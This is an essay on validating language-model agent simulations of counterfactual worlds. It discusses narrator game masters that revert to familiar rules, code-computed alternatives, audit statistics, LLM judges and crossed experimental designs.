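The agent can't find the cheese merely by writing that it has. However, the operator that writes the next plan receives the model's summary instead of the computed line about the cheese. If the summary wrongly reports success, the plan will be based on that error even though the recorded value is correct. In the valley, a summary that describes Ilse's grain as "safe" could cause the same problem. The designer can prevent this by changing the query so that the planning operator also receives the computed line.

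Sunehag and Leibo want the text to follow the designer's rules while remaining something the model could plausibly have written by itself. This aim of their framework needs care in a counterfactual world, because a model would not usually write about grain that halves indoors. After a few nights the text will contain correct examples for the model to follow, but the designer has to supply the first ones.

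Sunehag and Leibo's largest example is an economy with eight markets, including grain, bread, fish and labour, which ran for 250 steps. A market maker sees the demand and stock for each good and sets its price. The economy went through recurring cycles, which they present as reasonable market behaviour. If a language model sets the prices, patterns from human markets in its training data may help produce those cycles, even when code tracks the quantity of every good.

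### Worlds that code computes completely

LongChang, a framework for testing whether language models can discover strange physical laws, has no narrator. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) place the models in a virtual glass room with balls and boxes. Another language model designs each scene, including any altered law, and the framework turns the design into a simulation in MuJoCo, a program that computes how solid objects move and collide.

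The basic set has one ordinary room and 14 rooms that each alter one law. In one room, balls swap colours when they touch. In another, every third collision between the red ball and the blue ball sends both upwards. In a third, heavier objects fall more slowly, with a downward acceleration of

$$
a = g_0\sqrt{\frac{m_0}{m}}
$$

where *m* is the object's mass, *m*<sub>0</sub> is a standard mass of 1, and *g*<sub>0</sub> is 9.81, the usual figure for gravity on Earth. An object with four times the standard mass accelerates half as fast, so it takes about 1.4 times as long to fall the same distance. A narrator could write that the heavy ball fell slowly, but it would have trouble keeping to that ratio over hundreds of drops.

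The designing model can also make mistakes. When it develops new scenes from existing ones, automated tests compare the simulated movements with the stated law, and a reviewing model examines the program and the test results. The designer must revise any scene that fails. GPT-6 Astra both designed and reviewed the new scenes, so the reviewer may have missed the same things as the designer. But any remaining mistake is in a program that people can inspect, and it affects every run in the same way, whereas a narrator's mistakes can appear at any point and differ between runs.

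LongChang's list of laws also includes the default "Unspecified behavior follows Scene 01", where Scene 01 is the ordinary room. This writes the principle of minimal departure into the specification. Unlike a narrator's defaults, this rule is the same every time, and a researcher can look up what it covers.

Code can enforce strange social rules too. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 text games whose hidden rules are new or counterintuitive. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, but working hard doesn't. In another, the player runs a haunted inn and has to discover which guests can't have certain rooms or neighbours. The program describes the situation, lists the valid actions and computes the result of the player's choice. Ten games present the same situation on every attempt, while the other ten keep the underlying rule but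 change the characters, objects or layout.

Li and colleagues also had to decide what happens when a player tries something useless. In a game about combining gems, any pair without a recipe turns into slag, so a narrator doesn't have to invent a result. Because code determines everything, they could establish an exact reference score for 14 of the 20 games. But the player can take only the actions a programmer thought of, which include stealing lunch but not founding a trade union.

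*TerraLingua* (2026) gives agents more freedom by adding one kind of open-ended text to a coded world. The agents live on a grid, where they eat to gain energy and use some at every step. Having offspring also uses energy, and agents die when their energy or lifespan runs out. Uneaten food may spoil. At each step, the program offers an agent only the actions currently possible. For example, an agent can give energy to another agent or take some from it only if the other is nearby. The agent picks an action and may also send a message. The program collects all the agents' choices and carries them out in random order.

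Agents can also create artifacts, which are pieces of text that stay on the grid for others to read and edit. An artifact can contain anything, but it affects the world only through what its readers do. In one run, an artifact contained an order for all beings to report to two command hubs. Manifestos for freedom followed in response, and a later artifact contained a threat of destruction for unauthorised collaboration. The order had an effect only if agents chose to go to the hubs or to act against those who stayed away, whereas a narrator might have written that a frightened crowd obeyed.

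Commands and manifestos are familiar human institutions. They appeared without a game master, so they came from the agents' priors or circumstances, or from the way the designers set up the world. In a narrated world, the narrator would be another possible source.

But agents can't build every institution out of text. In *TerraLingua*, agents eat food as soon as they step on it, so they can't store it. An agent could create an artifact called "granary", but it would contain only text, not food.

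### The grain valley in code

In the valley, code can keep track of the grain while a language model interprets the villagers' attempts and describes the results. This short program shows how:

```
def turn(villager, attempt):
    action = translate(attempt, permitted_actions)   # language model
    if action is None:
        log_unmatched(villager, attempt)             # for the designer to read
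    elif possible(action, state):                    # code
        apply(action, state)                         # code

def night():
    for pile in state.grain:                         # code, even if no one acts
        if pile.under_roof:
            pile.kg = pile.kg * 0.5
        else:
            pile.kg = pile.kg * 1.1

def morning(villager):
    facts = visible_to(villager, state)              # code
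    text = describe(facts)                           # language model
    send(villager, facts, text)
    remember(facts)                                  # the text is not saved
```

If Ilse locks 40 kilograms of grain in the shed, the `night` function leaves her with 20, whether or not anyone mentions the grain. The narrator receives that figure afterwards and can't change it. In Concordia, a grounded variable that code updates every night could work the same way.

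The program also needs to know whether each pile is under a roof, so the designer can no longer leave open whether a cloth stretched over poles counts as one. If she asks a language model to decide, the model's prior about roofs becomes part of the calculation.

The `describe` step could still add misleading details, such as footprints beside the shed. The program therefore sends Ilse the facts along with the text, and saves only the facts in the game master's memory so that an invented thief doesn't return in later scenes. Ilse may still remember the footprints. A stricter version would send her only the facts, but that would give her fewer details to respond to.

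### Turning free text into a permitted action

Familiar assumptions can most easily return at the `translate` step, where a language model has to match Ilse's ordinary English to one of the limited actions the program accepts. Suppose she writes "I put the harvest away for the night", meaning that she rakes it into a heap in the field. The model will probably choose the action that moves grain under a roof, because people normally store a harvest indoors.

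The program then halves the grain, as the rule requires. According to the log, Ilse decided to store her harvest and lost half of it. A researcher who compares the outcome with the rules will find nothing wrong, and may conclude that Ilse was copying a human habit. One precaution is to show Ilse the chosen action before the program carries it out, so she can correct it.

The model made several translation errors in the PAYADOR trial. The recorded state mentioned that the girl calls her turtle Hojita. When players used that name, the model sometimes issued a command to move "Hojita", which the program rejected because it had no object with that name. In the second scenario, the player's character can put out a wall of fire by summoning a giant wave. When one player tried to summon it by playing the character's guitar, the model did not open the way. It also unlocked a cell for two players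 who had answered a riddle incorrectly, although the right answer was in its context.

The rejected turtle is easy to find in a log because the program reports an error. The unlocked cell is harder to notice because the program correctly carried out a change that the model should not have chosen. Góngora and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3 70B. Current models would probably recognise the turtle's nickname, but being better at finding a sentence's usual meaning won't necessarily help in the valley, where that meaning may be wrong.

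Some attempts will match nothing on the list of permitted actions. Suppose the villagers agree that anyone may take grain from any field, but nobody may take it indoors. If the program rejects this agreement, the researcher loses the kind of invention she hoped to see. If `translate` picks the nearest permitted action, a new form of common property may become a series of gifts between neighbours.

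The program above logs the attempt instead, and the designer can add a suitable action and run the simulation again. Her own ideas about common property will influence what she decides the new action does. If the villagers can see the list of actions, it can also suggest private property to them before anyone has acted, for example by including locking a door but not opening a field to everyone.

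LongChang avoids the translation problem for tools. To build a pendulum or a weighing platform, a model writes a formal description of the parts and joints, and MuJoCo computes how the device behaves. This works for devices nobody foresaw, because the same equations apply to any shape. However, another language model first reviews each design for physical validity, and it could reject a sound design that looks wrong by ordinary standards.

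No comparable equations predict what a newly invented court or commons would do to a village. For institutions, the approach in *TerraLingua* is more promising. The villagers could write their agreement on a board that everyone can read, and each could decide whether to follow it. The program would only have to track the grain, the doors and where people are, so it would not need to interpret the agreement.

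## Testing whether the narrator changed the result

Because code can't cover every institution villagers might invent, many experiments will still need a narrator. The researcher then has to find out how often the narrator broke the stated rules, and whether the agents would have behaved differently if it had followed them.

Searches of research preprints from 2025 onward found no study that measures how often a game master reverts to familiar rules when a society of agents lives under different ones. The benchmark by Liu and colleagues comes closest, but they caution that worlds with implicit rules, or with no code to check against, need separate validation. *From Script to Stage* (2025) altered a simulated world by making Kennedy take a hard line throughout the Cuban missile crisis. It measured how far events departed from history, which doesn't show whether the narration kept to a rule.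 For now, researchers have to test the narrator in their own simulations.

### Auditing the narration

Before the simulation runs, the researcher starts the audit by writing down which situations each stated rule governs, what outcome it requires, and what would happen in the human world instead. If she does this after reading the narration, she may accept a wrong outcome as reasonable because the scene is well written.

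| Situation | Correct | Wrong in the familiar direction | Wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilse lets go of a jar in her kitchen | It rises to the ceiling | It smashes on the floor | It hovers at waist height |
| 40 kg of grain spends a night in the shed | 20 kg remain | 40 kg remain | 30 kg remain |
| A knife slips from Ilse's hand in a field | It disappears into the sky | A child finds it in the grass | It turns up in the shed |

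The researcher can tell reversion from a failure to update the number in the second row by checking changes that happen in both worlds, such as Ilse eating 2 kilograms. If the narrator subtracts those correctly but never halves the stored grain, reversion is the more likely explanation.

Next, she draws turns at random from the log and uses the recorded state to identify which ones each rule governs. Searching the narration for the word "grain" would miss the mornings when the narrator did not mention it. The sample should cover early and late turns, since errors may accumulate. She also needs some turns in which nothing should rise or shrink, and she reports errors on these separately from the slip rate.

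Two people then label each turn without knowing which version of the simulation it came from. If a scene doesn't reveal the outcome, they follow the log to the first scene that does. For a social rule, such as promises lapsing at sunset, only a pattern can reveal a reversion. The researcher can instead compare how often neighbours resent a lapsed promise with how often they resent the same behaviour when there was no promise.

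Suppose a rule governs 200 turns, of which 180 have the correct outcome, 12 have the familiar one and 8 are wrong in some other way. The slip rate is 12/200, or 6%, and the total error rate is 10%. If the turns are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the slip rate runs from about 3.5% to 10.2%.

The researcher should also calculate the slip rate for each rule. If half of these turns were about jars and all 12 slips were about sheds, the rate is zero for gravity and 12% for stored grain, the rule that matters far more to the villagers' institutions. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues, 2025) compared 30 simulated months of an online forum with 30 real ones. The simulated posts that opened discussions were much more toxic than real ones, while the simulated comments were less toxic, so an average over posts and comments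 would likewise have hidden part of both errors.

### What sixty correct turns can show

A researcher who checks 60 turns and finds no slips may be tempted to report a slip rate of zero. But a narrator with a slip rate *s* gets 60 independent turns right with probability (1 − *s*)<sup>60</sup>. The highest rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes the probability 5%:

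$$
(1-s)^{60} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 4.9\%
$$

At that rate, a simulation with 1,000 governed outcomes would contain about 49 slips. To bring the limit down to 1%, the researcher would need about 300 turns without a slip.

Turns from the same run are not independent, because the narrator reads its own earlier outcomes, so ten correct turns from one village provide less evidence than ten from different villages. A standard approximation from survey statistics adjusts for this. If *n* turns come in groups of *m*, and ρ is the correlation between turns in the same group, they are worth about

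$$
n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}
$$

independent turns. The correlations in this table are only examples, and all three samples contain 60 turns and no slips.

| Where the turns come from | Equivalent independent turns | Highest compatible slip rate |
|---|---|---|
| One turn from each of 60 runs | 60 | 4.9% |
| Ten turns from each of 6 runs, ρ = 0.3 | about 16 | about 17% |
| Ten turns from each of 6 runs, ρ = 1 | 6 | about 39% |

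Taking one turn from each of many runs is the cleanest solution, but it takes a lot of compute. Otherwise, the researcher should treat the run as the unit of evidence. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with the party game Werewolf. It produced 4,335 replays from 30 games, but estimated uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole games. Resampling fails when an audit finds no slips, because every resample also has none and the interval has zero width. In that case the table's approach is safer.

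### Using a model as the judge

Labelling hundreds of turns by hand is slow, so researchers often have another language model do it. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) calls it self-evidently problematic to validate the realism of language models with language models, although the practice is spreading. In the valley simulation, the labelling model may also share the narrator's assumption that sheds protect grain, and Kim and colleagues found that models tend to accept wrong answers they would have given themselves.

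High agreement with human labels doesn't rule this out. If 10 of 100 turns contain slips, and a judge catches only 3 of them but labels the other 90 turns correctly, it agrees with the human labels 93% of the time but reports a slip rate of 3% instead of 10%.

The judge that Li and colleagues used to classify politeness had a weakness of this kind. It matched 91% of the labels on which their two researchers agreed, but only 70% in a dataset from another study. In that dataset, it labelled all 31 blunt statements correctly but only 1 of 14 indirect ones. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to how the other study assigned its labels. They may be right, but the overall figure still showed little about how the judge handled the rarer indirect statements.

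A researcher can test the judge by taking correct scenes from the valley, rewriting some so that the jar smashes or the grain survives, and counting how many of these errors the judge catches. Li and colleagues tested a different part of their system this way, with 315 constructed messages that either preserved or changed the original meaning. The check correctly identified 99.6% of one kind and 97.8% of the other.

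The judge's task is also easier if it receives the answer. The researcher can tell it that 20 kilograms should remain and ask what amount appears in the scene, instead of asking whether the scene follows the valley's rules. Code can then compare the two numbers.

### Crossing the rules with the narrator

An audit measures how often the narrator errs, but the same error rate can leave the villagers' choices unchanged or reverse them, depending on which outcomes are wrong. To measure the effect on the agents, the researcher needs four versions of the simulation, one for each combination of ordinary or altered rules with narrated or computed outcomes. The agents have the same model, character descriptions and starting memories in all four.

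In this invented example, the researcher records the share of villages that have a granary after 30 days:

| | Ordinary rules | Altered rules | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed outcomes | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Narrated outcomes | 80% | 55% | 25 points |

When code determines what happens to the grain, the altered rules reduce granary building by 60 percentage points. With a narrator, they reduce it by only 25. The narration therefore hid 35 points of the agents' response:

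$$
(80-20)-(80-55)=35
$$

More than half of the villages in the narrated versions still built granaries under the altered rules. A researcher who ran only these versions would probably conclude that the agents were copying a human habit. But the computed versions show that most of these villages would have stopped building them if their grain had really disappeared. Copying may explain the remaining 20%, but some of those villages may have needed more than 30 days to learn.

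The experiment has to include the ordinary rules because a narrator can encourage granary building in any world, for instance by mentioning thieves. Suppose the narrated figures were 90% under ordinary rules and 65% under altered ones. Comparing only the two versions with altered rules would give a gap of 45 points, but 10 of those points also appear under ordinary rules. Subtracting them shows that the hidden response is still 35 points. The altered rules still reduce building by 25 points under narration.

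The computed and narrated versions should differ only in what determines the outcome. If villagers in the computed version receive bare numbers while the others read lively descriptions, the difference in style may change how they behave, so a language model should describe the computed results too. Both versions also need the same list of permitted actions, because villagers in the narrated version could otherwise try things that the code doesn't allow. This limits the experiment to testing how the narrator handles things like grain, and not how it handles an institution that code can't represent.

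Small experiments of this kind are easy to overinterpret. If the percentages above came from 10 villages in each version, the 95% interval for the 35-point difference would run from about −18 to 88 points. With 40 villages in each version, which would require 160 complete simulations in total, it would run from about 9 to 61 points, and with 100 from about 18 to 52.

*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* offers a useful procedure for such comparisons, though it varies the agents' behavioural rules and not the narrator. The researchers choose the outcome measure and predict the direction of the effect in advance. They then adjust the baseline world until the outcome can rise or fall, without testing any of the rules they want to compare. In the valley, this would mean a baseline where some villages build a granary and others don't.

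They also read the logs to see whether events happened in the right order. In one of their simulations, a rule changed how much agents contributed to a shared fund in the first period, before anyone had seen what the others gave, so imitation could not have caused the change. If villagers in the altered valley avoid granaries on the first afternoon, before any grain has been stored indoors overnight, they are likewise responding to the description of the world and not to outcomes.

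Scripted villagers would make the comparison even clearer. A program could have each villager store half her harvest in the shed, leave half in the field, and then favour whichever half did better. Because these villagers have no expectations about sheds, the narrator is responsible if they abandon the shed when outcomes are computed but keep using it when outcomes are narrated. *Bias Cascade* (2026) used scripted agents for a related purpose, on a benchmark of 30 tasks with effects known from human subjects. Averaged over five runs, the scripted agents produced effects in the expected direction on all 30 tasks, and they scored 0.853 overall against 0.453 for the best simulation with language models. This shows that the environments allowed the correct effects to appear. It doesn't show that scripts are better models of people, because the researchers wrote them for these tasks.

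### Changing the model, the names or nothing at all

Some easier checks don't need a computed version. The first is to give the narrator a different language model and keep the agents as they are. If granary building changes, the narrator affects the result. If it doesn't, the two models may share an assumption.

Two or three models may also be too few. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had pairs of agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and changed only the format of their character descriptions. With GPT-5.2, agents described in a bullet list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than agents described in a plain paragraph with the same meaning. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. A researcher who tested only DeepSeek-V3.2 would have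 concluded that the format had little effect.

The second check is to rename familiar objects. The program can replace "shed" with an invented word in everything the narrator reads, then restore the original word before the villagers see the text, so their expectations don't change. If the narrator then halves the grain more reliably, the word "shed" was probably prompting the familiar outcome.

Ye and colleagues distinguish changes like this, which should make no difference, from changes to the situation itself. If the result depends on the word "shed", it depends on how the researcher built the simulation, but if it depends on whether half or a tenth of the stored grain is lost each night, the researcher has learned something about when villagers give up granaries.

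The third check is to replay identical actions. The researcher saves the simulation at dusk, just after Ilse decides to lock up her grain, and has the narrator continue from that point many times under each set of rules. Because Ilse's action is the same every time, any systematic difference comes from the narrator. If the grain survives in 38 of 40 replays under ordinary rules and 36 of 40 under altered rules, the halving rule has almost no effect at this step.

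A model can respond differently to the same prompt, so some replays must change nothing. When Li and colleagues replayed Werewolf games without altering a word, 14.2% of the other players' votes differed from the original game, as did 9.3% of the actions taken at night. Rewriting one speaker's messages in simpler or richer language changed about 4 percentage points more votes than a neutral paraphrase did, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Without the unaltered replays, much of the random variation could have been mistaken for an effect of language.

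A replay isolates one step, so only complete runs can show what would have happened next. If the grain had halved, for example, Ilse might have warned her neighbour, and the village might never have built its second shed.

### What such a simulation can be evidence for

A simulation can pass all these tests and still reveal little about people. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies in which language model agents were meant to represent human behaviour. In 22 of them, the only primary method of validation was subjective, such as asking whether the behaviour looked believable, and 15 of those used no other method at all. Most of the studies used a single run, which Larooij and Törnberg compare to drawing conclusions from a single case study. They argue that language models worsen the old problem of validating simulations. A simple model like Schelling's is useful because anyone can see how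 the result arises, whereas a simulation built from language models is itself hard to explain.

Believability is a particularly poor test in the valley, where dry grain at dawn is more believable than a half-empty shed. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) proposes a more suitable standard: a good simulator has to follow its constraints more closely, but need not look more realistic.

The validation advice that Vezhnevets and colleagues give Concordia users also needs some adaptation. They first recommend testing predictions on new data that could not have influenced the model. No one can collect data from the valley, but a researcher who has adjusted the narrator's prompt until it handles grain and gravity correctly can test it on a rule she has not used before. Their advice to compare models, vary incidental details and wording, and make as few modelling choices as possible, each as general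 as possible, also works in an invented world. They also suggest checking whether a model can reproduce the attitudes of particular human groups, but this does not work here because the villagers belong to none. They accept agreement with established theory as weaker evidence, but this test could even reward reversion if the theory describes ordinary farms.

*Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) uses a four-level scale to explain why reproducing a pattern is not enough to test counterfactuals. A level 0 simulation is a sandbox with no defined phenomenon to explain. A level 1 simulation produces a defined pattern. At level 2, the researcher proposes which parts of the simulation cause the pattern and what those parts correspond to, and at level 3 she adds evidence that could prove her wrong. The paper argues that a level 1 simulation can't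 be used to test counterfactuals because it contains no account of causes.

For the valley, a level 2 hypothesis might be that villagers abandon granaries because they see their grain disappear. The crossed experiment supplies level 3 evidence, since the hypothesis fails if villages respond the same way whether or not the losses really occur. Zhao and colleagues also warn that researchers often present evidence that an agent works as if it validated the whole simulation. Researchers could make the same mistake with narrators. Even if a model answers every test question about rising jars correctly, the village's institutions might have developed differently under another narrator.

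Anthis and colleagues are more optimistic about simulating people. They cite a test on 70 experiments with representative American samples, in which GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in average effects after adjustment for measurement error. In another study, agents built from interviews predicted people's survey answers 85% as well as those people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. These results come from familiar human settings, where a model's prior is an advantage. Anthis and colleagues list five unsolved challenges, including generalisation to unfamiliar contexts and the possibility that a model gives humanlike answers for non-humanlike reasons.

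Part of this disagreement disappears if the researcher wants to know how language model agents behave, because the agents then don't have to resemble people. Larooij and Törnberg's review excluded studies that did not aim to represent human behaviour, but their objections to single runs and to models judging models still apply.

The two sides also disagree less about exploratory work than their conclusions suggest. Anthis and colleagues recommend cautious use in pilot studies, where finding an interesting possibility can matter more than avoiding a false positive. Larooij and Törnberg describe the field as in an early experimental stage and see some promise in using simulations to study how shared stories shape a society. By either standard, a single narrated run in which the villagers start sharing their fields would be a good reason to run the four versions.
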